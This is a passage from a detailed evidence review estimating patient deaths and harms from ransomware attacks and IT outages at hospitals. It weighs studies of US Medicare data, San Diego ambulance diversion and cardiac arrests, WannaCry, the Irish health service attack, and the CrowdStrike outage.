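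Matching was reasonable, since the original comparison hospitals were not very similar to the attacked ones. In 2019, attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions, compared with 2,275 at all unattacked hospitals and 2,775 at the matched ones. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, made up 7% of the attacked group, 28% of all unattacked hospitals and 20% of the matched ones. Matching removed less than half of each difference. In-hospital mortality also remained higher at attacked hospitals, at 3.1% compared with 2.7%, although the equation accounts for differences that do not change over time.

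Still, a choice about comparison hospitals raised the main estimate by about two-thirds. The higher figures are probably nearer the truth, because the two published estimates agree closely and the comparison with hospitals attacked later gave more than 1.2 points in both versions. Anyone using them to estimate deaths should also test a value as low as 0.8 points, because a different and defensible analysis of these attacks produced it.

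When McGlave and colleagues excluded two large attacks, on the hospital chain Universal Health Services and on the Hackensack health system, their estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points. Those two attacks therefore do not account for the result, although the lower estimate was then just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

If outages kill patients, worse outages should kill more, and the working paper found this pattern. The increase was 1.28 to 1.87 points for the 31 attacks in which news reports mentioned ambulance diversion or delays to scheduled care, compared with 0.77 to 1.23 for all attacks. This makes a coincidence less likely, but the intervals around these estimates overlap heavily. News reports are also an imperfect guide to severity. For example, journalists may investigate an attack more closely if patients have died.

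The working paper also found a larger increase among Black patients, of 2.20 to 2.27 percentage points, or 62 to 73% in relative terms. McGlave and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that strain on hospitals harmed Black patients more than white patients. Some of that research traced the difference to clinicians' biased decisions and to how hospitals share out scarce resources. The claims data cannot show whether the same thing happened during attacks. If it did, the average added risk would hide much of the harm to Black patients.

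### The missing rise in 30-day mortality

In the working paper, in-hospital mortality rose, but 30-day mortality, which counts deaths wherever they occur, did not rise detectably. The estimated increases were 0.17 percentage points compared with hospitals in the same state and 0.29 points compared with hospitals attacked later. For severe attacks, they were 0.26 and 0.52 points. If an attack kills people who would otherwise have lived for years, both measures should rise by about the same amount. A sceptic could conclude that attacks changed where patients died, or moved their deaths by a few days, without shortening their lives much.

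The revision does not clearly resolve this. The published abstract and appendix report only in-hospital mortality for attacked hospitals, although a note under one appendix table still mentions the 30-day measure. The argument therefore has to rely on the working paper's figures.

Some frail patients who died in hospital because of an attack might otherwise have died at home a week or two later. Hastening their deaths is a real harm, but an estimate that counted each one the same as the death of a healthy 40-year-old would exaggerate the loss.

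Attacks may also have changed where some patients died without hastening their deaths. Dying patients often leave the hospital for a hospice, a nursing home or their own home. If the records system is down, the hospital may be unable to arrange the transfer, and the patient dies there instead. Such deaths would account for part of the rise in in-hospital mortality. Researchers could test this with Medicare claims by checking whether discharges to hospices fell at attacked hospitals as deaths there rose.

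The study may also have been too small to detect a rise in 30-day mortality. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.83 to 1.17 percentage points for the same-state estimate, and from −0.77 to 1.35 for the comparison with later victims. Both intervals include zero, but they also include the full increase in in-hospital mortality from the same comparison (0.77 and 1.23 points, respectively). If every extra in-hospital death was of a patient who would otherwise have survived the month, 30-day mortality would have risen by those same amounts. The study would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the smaller increase and about a three-in-five chance of detecting the larger. Its failure to find an increase is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

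The starting point of the 30-day count could also matter. The working paper gives it as discharge in its description of the data, but as admission in a note to its results. If the count began at admission, it would miss some deaths during long stays. For example, a patient who had been in hospital for 25 days when the attack began and died ten days later would count towards in-hospital mortality but not 30-day mortality. Many of the patients in hospital on any given day have long stays, so this could hide part of a real effect.

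Low statistical power is enough to explain why the 30-day result was not significant, but it does not fully explain why the 30-day estimates were so small. In all four comparisons, the 30-day estimate was between a fifth and just over a quarter of the in-hospital estimate. The comparisons share many of the same patients, so they are not independent, but they give some reason to think that a number of the extra deaths were early or displaced.

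An estimate of harm should reflect both possibilities. If every extra patient who died in hospital would otherwise have survived, the published results imply 69 to 76 lives lost among these patients. If the ratio in the working paper's main comparisons also holds for the published results, only about 15 to 18 of those 69 to 76 would otherwise have been alive at the end of the 30 days. There is fairly good evidence that more patients die in hospital during an attack, but poor evidence on how much sooner they die than they otherwise would have.

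### Patients and years outside the study

The study covers only fee-for-service Medicare patients. It leaves out people with private insurance, children, and older people who have chosen a private Medicare plan. The average age of the inpatients was about 74. The total number of deaths across all patients is very likely higher, as the researchers expected. The added risk for each younger patient is probably lower, because younger people are less likely to die in hospital, but the Medicare results don't show how large it is. Estimating deaths among all patients from these results therefore requires further assumptions.

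The main mortality estimate also leaves out patients taken by ambulance to other hospitals and patients harmed later by cancelled care. McGlave and colleagues did look for extra deaths at neighbouring hospitals and found none.

The number of attacks (74) limits the study's precision more than the number of hospital stays (278,000) does. Patients in the same attack share the same outage, backups and staff, so their outcomes are not independent. McGlave and colleagues allow for this by clustering the standard errors by attack, which is why the confidence intervals are so wide.

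Many of the attacks happened in 2020 and 2021, so the results partly reflect conditions during the pandemic. The equation controls for nationwide waves of Covid-19, but it cannot fully control for a local outbreak that fills the attacked hospital and misses comparison hospitals elsewhere in the state. Comparing exposed with unexposed patients reduces this bias, because both groups were admitted to the same hospital within a few weeks of each other. Even if the estimates are right for those years, an outage may have done more harm in a hospital that was already full than it would in a normal winter.

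Hospitals and attackers have both changed since 2021. Some hospitals now rehearse for downtime, which should reduce the risk to patients, but others now depend on more connected systems or have fewer staff who remember working on paper, which should increase it. The published estimates do not show which change has mattered more.

Evidence is particularly lacking for rural hospitals. Their admissions fell by about as much as those of urban hospitals, but the rise in deaths may differ because the next hospital is farther away. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash has a $2.4 million award from the National Institutes of Health to study the long-term effects of ransomware on rural and safety-net hospitals. Safety-net hospitals mainly serve poor and uninsured patients. The project will use the same Medicare data and attack database, and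 add a survey of doctors who have worked through an attack.

### Deaths after a data breach

*Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) linked security failures at hospitals to patient deaths. It measured something different, so its result is not earlier evidence for the same effect.

Choi and colleagues combined the health department's breach register with death rates at more than 3,000 hospitals, about 10% of which had suffered a breach, according to Krebs on Security (2019). In the period after a breach, as many as 36 more patients died for every 10,000 heart attacks. Patients with a suspected heart attack also waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that doctors use to decide on treatment. Choi and colleagues attributed these increases to the security changes that hospitals made afterwards,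 rather than to the breach itself. Such changes can slow staff down, for example by adding a log-in step before a nurse can open a patient's record.

McGlave and colleagues studied patients in the days and weeks when an attack had disabled a hospital's computers, whereas Choi and colleagues studied what happened after breaches, when the computers were usually working. Many of those breaches never interrupted care. McGlave and colleagues point out that the register covers a very wide range of events, including misplaced laptops and staff looking at records without permission. Because a lost laptop does not stop a laboratory from reporting blood tests, an effect that follows breaches of every kind is weak evidence of how dangerous an outage is.

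The link between breaches and later deaths may have causes other than security changes. After a breach, a hospital may replace its records system, change its management or cut spending to pay for lawyers, and each of these could affect care. Hospitals with weak security may also have other problems that get worse over the same years. Security measures that slow staff down could explain the delay in electrocardiograms, but a general decline in the emergency department would explain it equally well. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which hospitals added which security measures and when, and then check whether delays grew more at those hospitals than at others.

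If Choi and colleagues are right, an estimate would have to count this harm separately. The harm would depend on the number of breaches, whether or not they disrupted care, and would affect heart attack patients treated after a breach. A hospital that treats 300 heart attacks a year would have about one extra death a year at the highest estimate. AI-enabled theft of records could then lead to deaths even if no hospital lost the use of its computers, and hospitals could prevent some of those deaths by choosing security measures that do not slow emergency care. The evidence is too indirect to include this effect in a central estimate of deaths from outages.

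## Effects on neighbouring hospitals

The mortality estimates for attacked hospitals leave out diverted patients and the patients at the neighbouring hospitals that receive them. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals* reports that 72 of the 306 hospital referral regions in the United States contained an attacked hospital between 2016 and 2021, so attacks could have affected neighbouring hospitals in almost a quarter of regions.

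### A month of diverted ambulances in San Diego

The most detailed evidence comes from San Diego County, where ransomware hit Scripps Health on 1 May 2021. Scripps ran four acute hospitals with more than 1,300 beds and handled about a quarter of the region's inpatient stays. It lost its electronic records and imaging, diverted emergency ambulances and took four weeks to recover.

In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two hospitals run by their own institution, the University of California San Diego, which handled about 11% of the region's inpatient stays. They compared visits to the two emergency departments across three four-week periods, 19,857 visits in total.

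| Two neighbouring hospitals combined | Before (3–30 April) | During (1–28 May) | After (29 May–25 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median time in the department, patients later admitted (minutes) | 614 | 822 | 680 |
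| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan, suspected strokes (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 20 |

During the attack, daily visits rose by 15.1% and ambulance arrivals by 35.2%. About two-thirds of the additional visits came by ambulance (613 of 925), probably because ambulance crews follow diversion requests while people who make their own way may not know about them. Patients who needed a bed spent about three and a half hours longer in the emergency department. The county's hospitals together spent a median of 47 hours a day on diversion, up from 27.

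The number of patients who left without being seen rose by 202, or 127.8%, and their share of visits rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Nobody knows what happened to most of these extra patients. Dameff and colleagues found no significant change in the share of patients who came back within seven days, but they could count only returns to the same two hospitals. Their data would not show whether a patient who left had died at home or sought help elsewhere.

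Because the study compares the two hospitals only with themselves, the results depend heavily on which month serves as the baseline. Daily visits in June, after Scripps had recovered, were still almost 10% higher than in April. Some of that increase may have been a lingering effect of the attack, but emergency departments may also have been getting busier for other reasons, such as the season or the pandemic. Visits during the attack were only 5% higher than in June, a difference that chance could explain. Even compared with June, however, ambulance arrivals were 23% higher during the attack, and the number of patients leaving unseen was 38% higher.

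The number of confirmed strokes more than doubled, from 22 to 47, which was also 68% higher than the number in June. The attack would not have caused strokes across the county, so most of the extra patients had presumably been diverted from Scripps hospitals. Three of those hospitals normally received stroke patients, and the fourth was a specialist stroke and trauma centre.

Yet stroke treatment did not slow down. The median time from arrival hardly changed for a brain scan, a clot-dissolving drug (35 minutes before the attack and 33 during it) or the start of a procedure to remove the clot (85 and 79 minutes). The treatment times come from very few patients, and only nine received the drug during the attack. Still, they suggest that the hospitals prioritised their most urgent patients and that less urgent ones did most of the extra waiting.

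These times start at the hospital door, so they do not include the ambulance journey. The share of stroke patients treated gives some indirect evidence of whether those journeys became longer. Doctors can use these treatments only within hours of a stroke, so the share should have fallen if many patients had arrived too late. It stayed at about a third, with seven treatments for 22 strokes before the attack and 16 for 47 during it.

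Dameff and colleagues had no data from the region's two other large health systems, whose six hospitals handled 37% of inpatient stays. Those hospitals may have coped better or worse than the ones studied.

### Cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the brain begins to die within minutes. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, counted 78 cardiac arrests at the two hospitals over the same three periods. They recorded how many patients left hospital alive and how many of those had good brain function, meaning at most moderate disability.

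| Patients | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| – survived to discharge | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| – survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Arrests in hospital | 11 | 16 | 7 |
| – survived to discharge | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| – survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 4 |

For cardiac arrests outside hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40% (four of ten patients) in the month before the attack to 4.5% (one of 22) in the month of the attack, then returned to about 42%. Because there were so few patients, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 12% to 74% for the month before the attack and 0.1% to 23% for the month of the attack. The fall could be as small as about 7 percentage points or as large as 64.

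The result is also fragile. The P value for the fall was 0.02, but it would have been about 0.06, no longer statistically significant, if one more of the 22 patients treated during the attack had recovered well. However, outcomes in the month after the attack were as good as in the month before. Across those two months, nine out of 22 patients recovered well, compared with one out of 22 during the attack. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so something else probably made outcomes worse, although the size of the effect is very uncertain.

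The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on brain function. Four of the 22 patients survived to discharge during the attack, compared with four of ten before it, and the differences between the three periods were not statistically significant (P = 0.24). Treating the fall in good recoveries from 40% to 4.5% as a rise in mortality would overstate deaths, because three of the patients without a good recovery were alive when they left hospital.

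Longer ambulance journeys are one possible cause. Pham and colleagues suggest that diversion may have delayed advanced care, but they call this speculative because they lacked complete data on transport times. Each of the two hospitals was less than a mile from a Scripps hospital, so a patient diverted from that Scripps hospital to its neighbour would have lost little time. Other patients may have lost more, since hospitals across the county were diverting ambulances for more of the day than usual.

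Crowding fits some of the evidence better. The average number of patients in intensive care rose from 66.5 to 77.4, and the number waiting in the emergency department for a bed rose from 14.5 to 25. Outcomes also worsened for patients who were already inside the two hospitals when their hearts stopped, and so did not need an ambulance. Good recoveries among them fell from four out of 11 to one out of 16, but this fall was not statistically significant on its own (P = 0.13), so it is only weak evidence.

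The hospitals may instead have received patients who were less likely to survive anywhere. A defibrillator can restart the heart only from certain rhythms, and 21% of arrests began with one of them during the attack, compared with 33% before and 47% after. This difference could be due to chance or a different mix of patients. Delay could also explain it, because these rhythms soon fade without treatment. Pham and colleagues did not have complete data on whether anyone saw the patient collapse or started chest compressions, both of which strongly affect survival.

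Data on the whole county would help to separate these explanations. Ambulance services recorded 225 cardiac arrests in the county before the attack and 258 during it, an increase that chance could explain. In May, the two neighbouring hospitals received 24 patients who had had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, double the forecast of 12, so diversion probably moved many of these patients from one hospital to another. Following all 258 patients would show whether more people in the county died or whether the deaths happened at different hospitals.

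### Where displaced patients go

The San Diego attack was a single, severe case. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) compared eight attacks in California and also tracked nearby hospitals. Emergency visits to the 15 attacked hospitals fell by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, and admissions fell by almost the same amounts, according to Drug Topics' *The Effect of Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals and Adjacent Health Systems*. Gotkine reports that emergency visits to nearby hospitals rose for four weeks, peaking at 7% above normal in the third week.

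The 7% peak is about half the 15% rise in San Diego. Abouk and Powell identified 17 nearby hospitals. If these were about as large as the 15 attacked hospitals, they took in roughly half the lost visits at the peak. The other patients may have gone further away, waited, or not sought care.

Admissions at the nearby hospitals did not change significantly. They may have risen by too little to detect, with the displaced patients spread over many hospitals. TechTarget notes that Abouk and Powell did not study patients' health. Their results therefore show how many people moved but not whether moving harmed them.

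The national Medicare study by McGlave and colleagues suggests that few patients went without care altogether. During an attack, emergency visits fell sharply at the attacked hospitals but did not fall across the whole referral region, so other hospitals in the region must have taken in nearly all of the displaced patients. They also appear to have taken in the most urgent ones. The share of admissions for heart attack, stroke and sepsis fell at attacked hospitals but barely changed across the region.

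A few of the sickest patients may have left the region. In the published appendix by McGlave and colleagues, the unplanned share of the region's admissions fell from about 83% to about 82% in the first week of an attack, and an index of how much treatment patients needed fell by about 4%. Both changes were statistically significant and would follow if hospitals sent some complex emergencies to specialist centres further away. A comparison of hospitals within the region would miss any harm to those patients.

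### Why the Medicare study found no extra deaths

McGlave and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which seems to conflict with the cardiac arrest results. They used the same difference-in-differences method as for attacked hospitals and defined "neighbouring" in three ways. The table shows how in-hospital mortality changed among patients already in a neighbouring hospital when the attack began. Average mortality was about 4%. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

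| Neighbouring hospitals | Change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same referral region | +0.13 | −0.16 to 0.42 |
| Same health service area (a smaller local market) | +0.18 | −0.27 to 0.63 |
| Nearest hospital | +0.03 | −0.87 to 0.93 |

The estimate for the whole referral region is the most precise. It is good evidence that a typical patient at a neighbouring hospital faces much less added risk than a patient at an attacked one, where the published estimates were 1.27 and 1.40 points. The nearest hospital probably receives the most diverted patients, but the interval for that hospital is wide enough to include an increase of 0.9 points.

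Even a small added risk could mean many deaths, because neighbouring hospitals have far more patients in total than the attacked ones. An average referral region has about 15 general hospitals, so the 72 affected regions contained roughly 900 neighbouring ones. If each had about 22 Medicare patients in its beds, two-thirds as many as an attacked hospital, about 20,000 patients were exposed. An added risk of 0.13 percentage points would then mean about 26 deaths. The interval's upper limit of 0.42 points would mean about 85, more than the 69 to 76 deaths estimated at the attacked hospitals. The interval also includes zero and a small fall in deaths, so this calculation shows only that the study could have missed a toll of that size, not that the attacks killed patients at neighbouring hospitals.

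The patients in the table were also at lower risk than those arriving during the attack, because they already had a bed and a diagnosis before any diverted ambulance arrived. The San Diego delays affected people in the emergency department. The working paper partly addresses this, because it also found no increase in mortality among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals during the first week. But that group mixes diverted patients with a much larger number who would have gone to the same hospital anyway. The analysis also includes only admitted patients, so it would miss anyone who died in the ambulance or the emergency department. In San Diego, doctors never restored a heartbeat in ten of the 22 patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital during the attack.

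Averages can hide harm to patients with rare conditions. If survival to discharge had stayed at 40% during the attack in San Diego, about nine of those 22 patients would have lived instead of four, so the attack might have caused about five deaths. The two emergency departments admitted 1,722 patients that month, and five more deaths among them would raise mortality by about 0.3 percentage points. That is about the smallest increase the region-wide Medicare comparison could have detected, and it could have done so only if every neighbouring hospital had been affected as badly as these two.

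Few neighbouring hospitals would have received many more patients. If hospitals with a fifth of a region's patients lost a fifth of them to the region's other hospitals, those hospitals would gain only 5% on average. The Medicare estimates also include the many attacks that barely disrupted care. A hospital may have enough spare staff and beds to treat a few more patients safely for a week, but may not have enough to handle a third more ambulances for a month.

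The two sets of results are therefore compatible. For patients already in a neighbouring hospital, an estimate of deaths can reasonably use zero added risk as its central value and also test a value of about 0.4 points. The estimate needs a separate term for diverted patients with time-critical emergencies, with a higher added risk and far fewer people. The San Diego data are too limited to estimate that risk, but they give good reason not to assume it is zero.

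### When the next hospital is far away

Diversion can delay patients much longer in the countryside than in a city where another hospital is nearby. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* found that the distance and travel time to the nearest unattacked hospital were four to seven times greater for attacked rural hospitals than for attacked urban ones. If the urban journey took five minutes, the equivalent rural journey would take 20 to 35 minutes.

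Rural patients also seem less able to go elsewhere in an emergency. In the first week of an attack, emergency visits fell by 10.0% at rural hospitals and 19.3% at urban ones, while outpatient visits fell by 35.3% at rural hospitals and 22.0% at urban ones. Rural patients may postpone appointments but still go to the local hospital in an emergency because no other hospital is within reach. Rural hospitals may also be more reluctant to divert ambulances for the same reason. Either would mean more harm to patients at the attacked hospital or in transit, and less to patients at neighbouring hospitals.

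The San Diego results do not automatically apply to rural areas, because the neighbouring hospitals in that study were large teaching hospitals less than a mile from the attacked ones. A small rural hospital might receive fewer diverted patients, but might also have only a few spare beds.

The disruption at Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire affects an area of this kind. The hospital was still on ambulance diversion on 3 December, after more than three weeks, EMS1 reports. It said on 20 November that a server outage had limited its computer systems, according to NHPR's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026). On 1 December it told residents that it had restored several smaller programs but could not say when the rest would return. Federal law enforcement is investigating, according to McLaughlin.

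The neighbouring Cheshire Medical Center is asking ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere to try to keep room for its sickest patients. The San Diego hospitals similarly kept treating strokes promptly while other people waited longer. But Cheshire's request also shifts some of the burden to a third group of hospitals, further from the attack. The longer journeys also keep ambulances away from their own towns, which could delay the response to the next emergency there.

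A study that looked only at Monadnock and its nearest neighbour would miss these effects. Using the third group of hospitals for comparison would also hide some of the harm at Cheshire. Ambulance records for the whole area would avoid both problems, because they show how long each patient waited for an ambulance and how far it travelled, whichever hospital it went to.

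## Outages that hit many hospitals at once

When one hospital loses its computers, most of its patients can go elsewhere, but they may have nowhere to go if many hospitals fail together. AI could make such widespread outages more common by helping attackers work at scale. The closest evidence comes from past outages that spread through shared software, networks or suppliers.

| Outage | Hospitals | Duration | Care lost | Measured effect on deaths |
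|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, England, 2017 | 34 infected NHS trusts, plus others disrupted | About a week | About 2,900 admissions and 13,500 outpatient appointments | No detected rise in emergency department deaths |
| Irish health service, 2021 | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services | 130 days to restore 99% of applications | No reliable total | None in the state auditor's report |
| CrowdStrike, United States, 2024 | 759 of the 2,232 hospitals studied | Mostly under six hours | Not measured | Not measured |

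### WannaCry in England

On Friday 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread worldwide. Its makers were not targeting England's National Health Service (NHS), but it locked staff at 34 NHS trusts out of computers and medical devices. A trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals or other services. Dozens of other trusts escaped infection but still lost services because they shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening.

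*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones before, during and after the week after the attack. Daily admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6%. Planned admissions fell by 9%, almost entirely because of fewer day cases, and emergency admissions fell by 4%. Infected trusts also cancelled about 50% more outpatient appointments than uninfected ones, and five of them diverted ambulances. At least 139 of the appointments cancelled during the attack were for patients with suspected cancer.

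Other hospitals seem to have absorbed the most urgent patients, since emergency admissions across England were slightly above their usual level. But emergency department visits across England were about 3,400 below usual, close to the 3,800 visits that the infected trusts lost. Ghafur and colleagues attribute the national dip to ordinary variation between weeks. A simpler possible explanation is that people with minor problems saw the news and stayed at home.

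The study found no difference in emergency department deaths between infected and uninfected trusts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day. A trust normally had only 0.3 such deaths a day, so the upper limit is a rise of about a third. Across the 28 or so infected trusts with emergency departments, that would be about 20 extra deaths in the week.

The measure also leaves out everyone who died after leaving the emergency department. Infected trusts admitted about 25,000 emergency patients that week. If the attack had raised those patients' risk of dying by 0.1 percentage points, 25 more would have died on the wards, uncounted. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a "crude measure" of harm and warn that the outage may have prevented some events from being recorded.

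The result is reasonable evidence that a week of partial disruption did not cause many deaths in emergency departments. It doesn't show that WannaCry killed nobody, and it is even weaker evidence about the effects of an attack that lasts a month.

### A worrying number from a study of something else

Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, reported a result that seems to contradict this. They compared about 135 English trusts to test whether hospitals gave better care when they could see family doctors' records. Their regression for 2017 included WannaCry as one of several background variables. Trusts affected by WannaCry scored 7.282 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.429 to 11.135) on a yearly index that compares a trust's deaths, in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, with the number expected for its patients.

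The coefficient makes sense only if 100 on the index is the expected number of deaths, so it means roughly 7% more deaths over the year. WannaCry could hardly have caused that increase, which equals nearly four weeks of normal deaths (0.073 × 52 = 3.8). To add that many in one week, the attack would have had to raise that week's deaths to almost five times the normal number. McGlave and colleagues found a relative increase in deaths of about a third among American inpatients, in attacks that usually lasted longer.

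A better explanation is that the trusts WannaCry hit already had higher mortality. A trust short of money may have both old computers and overstretched wards. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for staffing, bed occupancy and local deprivation, but they compared different trusts within one year, so any remaining difference would look like an effect of the attack. Ghafur and colleagues compared each trust with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between trusts.

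Zhang and colleagues do not claim causation and say that the link needs investigation. Until someone checks whether the same trusts had an equally high index in 2016, the coefficient should not go into an estimate of deaths, even as an upper limit.

Yearly figures can also hide a real effect, because a few bad weeks would barely change the average. Straw and colleagues describe a study that found no difference in mortality at a trauma hospital between years with and without a ransomware attack.

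### Ireland's four months of recovery

The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) is a much closer guide to a long, hostile outage. The HSE provides public health care to about five million people. Ransomware struck it on 14 May 2021. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the HSE commissioned, reports its managers' estimate that the attackers encrypted 80% of its systems. The HSE switched off the whole network to contain the damage, so staff also lost systems that the ransomware had not touched. According to The Stack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

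The attackers released a decryption key within a week, although the HSE paid no ransom. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications a month after the attack, and it took 130 days to restore 99% of them. PwC concluded that recovery would very probably have taken much longer without the key, and that some data would have been permanently lost.

Hospitals could still take X-rays during the outage, but staff could not see older images or send new ones to another hospital. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, which interrupted some cancer patients' treatment. Straw and colleagues also cite concerns that hospitals had lost Covid-19 screening results and might place infectious patients on the wrong wards.

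The effect varied with how much each service relied on computers. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 staff for *A resilient workforce*. Participants from hospital and maternity services, which had no paper alternative, described treating patients without their histories. One community worker whose service still used paper called the impact "negligible".

Nobody can give a reliable total for the care that patients lost. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, notes that Covid-19 was also causing many cancellations and that its effect is hard to separate from the attack's. It does not estimate deaths and describes the long-term effect on patients as undetermined.

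Pressure ulcers, or bedsores, are one of the few measured outcomes. Patients can develop them when they lie in one position for too long. In a study that Straw and colleagues cite, the share of Irish hip-fracture patients who developed one in hospital rose from 2.1% before the attack to 3.1% afterwards. The outage could plausibly have caused the increase, because nurses busy with paper records have less time to turn patients and may miss a risk assessment.

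But the national rate also moves by about one percentage point without an attack. Echo Live's *40% of patients admitted with hip fractures to CUH* gives a rate of 3%, apparently for 2020, before the attack. The Journal reports 3% for 2022 and 4% for 2023. In 2023, the rate was 12% at one hospital and between 1% and 6% at the others. NOCA's *Irish Hip Fracture Database National Report 2023* also records a one-point rise that year, long after the HSE had restored its computers. The 2.1% starting point may simply have been unusually low. A study would need about 4,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.1% to 3.1%.

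If the attack caused the whole rise, it injured about ten more of every 1,000 hip-fracture patients. This figure belongs in an estimate of injuries, but converting it into deaths would require more evidence.

Deaths are harder to study in Ireland than in the American attacks because the outage was national. Difference-in-differences requires unaffected hospitals for comparison, and every public hospital in Ireland depended on the HSE to some extent. Researchers could instead compare hospitals by how badly the attack hit them. The Comptroller and Auditor General lists 17 voluntary hospitals, which are independently owned but state-funded. Some lost their own systems, while others mostly lost access to national ones. Comparing these groups would show only the additional harm from the more severe outage, so it would understate the total.

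### A hospital chain and shared suppliers

In September 2020, ransomware disrupted Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain. McGlave and colleagues included the attack in their Medicare study. Their estimates of added mortality fell slightly when they excluded this attack and the one on the Hackensack system, which suggests that patients in these two large attacks faced at least as much added risk as patients in smaller ones. However, the change is far too small to distinguish from chance. The result also combines the two attacks, so it gives no separate estimate for Universal Health Services, and it omits the chain's many psychiatric hospitals because the study covered only general hospitals.

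In February 2024, an attack hit Change Healthcare, which processes payments and insurance claims. An outage there could harm patients even while every hospital's own computers kept working. The number of people whose records the attack exposed can't be used to estimate how many went without treatment.

If a pharmacy cannot confirm a patient's insurance, the patient may have to pay the full price or leave without the drug. Straw and colleagues found social media posts reporting that prescription prices jumped during cyberattacks because discount coupons had failed, and that patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, could not get their medicines covered. Such posts are evidence that the problem occurs, but they don't show how often or how many patients became ill as a result.

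McGlave and colleagues studied patients in hospitals that were themselves attacked, so the added risk they measured doesn't apply to an attack on a shared supplier such as Change Healthcare. To measure the harm from the Change attack, researchers could compare patients whose pharmacies relied on the company with patients whose pharmacies used a competitor, and check whether the first group filled fewer prescriptions and later needed more emergency care.

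Stocks can protect patients when a supplier fails. After a cyberattack on the medical equipment company Stryker in March 2026, the British Orthopaedic Association advised surgeons to continue operating as planned, and said that Stryker had significant stock available and was setting up temporary ordering systems (BOA, 2026). Hospitals cannot stockpile blood test results, so an attack on a shared laboratory, such as the one on Synnovis in London in 2024, can affect patients at several hospitals within hours. Straw and colleagues report that after an attack on South Africa's national laboratory service, diagnoses were delayed most often in general surgery and kidney medicine.

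### The CrowdStrike accident

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. Customers had to repair each affected computer by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals using a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks. The system checked remotely, every few hours, whether hospitals' internet services responded. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption after the CrowdStrike update. In one set of scans, 58% of the disrupted hospitals recovered within six hours, and 8% took more than 48 hours.

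The researchers then tried to identify what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They classified 239 as directly relevant to patients, including portals for viewing health records, imaging systems and fetal monitors. More than half were irrelevant to care or could not be identified. A hospital could therefore be among the 759 even if its outage put no patient at risk.

The total could also be too low. Tully and colleagues used two kinds of scan, and only 93 hospitals showed a disruption in both, so either kind alone would have missed many of the affected hospitals. Neither could detect most systems that run only inside a hospital. The data came largely from hospitals that use Epic's record software, so the 34% may not hold for the whole country.

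The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that one fault in shared software can disrupt hundreds of hospitals on the same morning. By comparison, McGlave and colleagues used the THREAT database to identify 163 hospitals attacked over six years. But the number of hospitals is a poor measure of harm when outages differ so much in length. If the CrowdStrike outage disrupted each affected hospital for half a day on average, it caused about 380 hospital-days of disruption. If three-quarters of the 163 attacked hospitals were disrupted for the 16-day average in THREAT, the attacks caused about 2,000. An outage that affected as many hospitals as CrowdStrike's but lasted 16 days would cause about 12,000 hospital-days of disruption, six times as many as those six years of attacks.

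An outage caused by an attack would probably last longer than the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's customers soon knew the cause and had a fix, their data were intact, and nobody was trying to stop them from recovering. After an attack, staff also have to make sure the intruders have gone. Irish hospitals with signs of an intruder had to pass three stages of checks before they could use the internet normally again. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident, puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days.

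One advantage of the accident for research is that criminals did not choose the victims. Whether a hospital was hit depended on its software and had little to do with how sick its patients were that day. Tully and colleagues did not study patients' outcomes, but others could compare deaths at affected and unaffected hospitals.

Even that study might not detect a rise in deaths. If each of the 759 hospitals had 33 Medicare inpatients, as the attacked hospitals did, about 25,000 patients were exposed. If 4% to 6% of them would ordinarily die, the comparison could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, or roughly 100 to 130 deaths. A few hours of downtime could therefore kill several dozen people without producing a detectable change.

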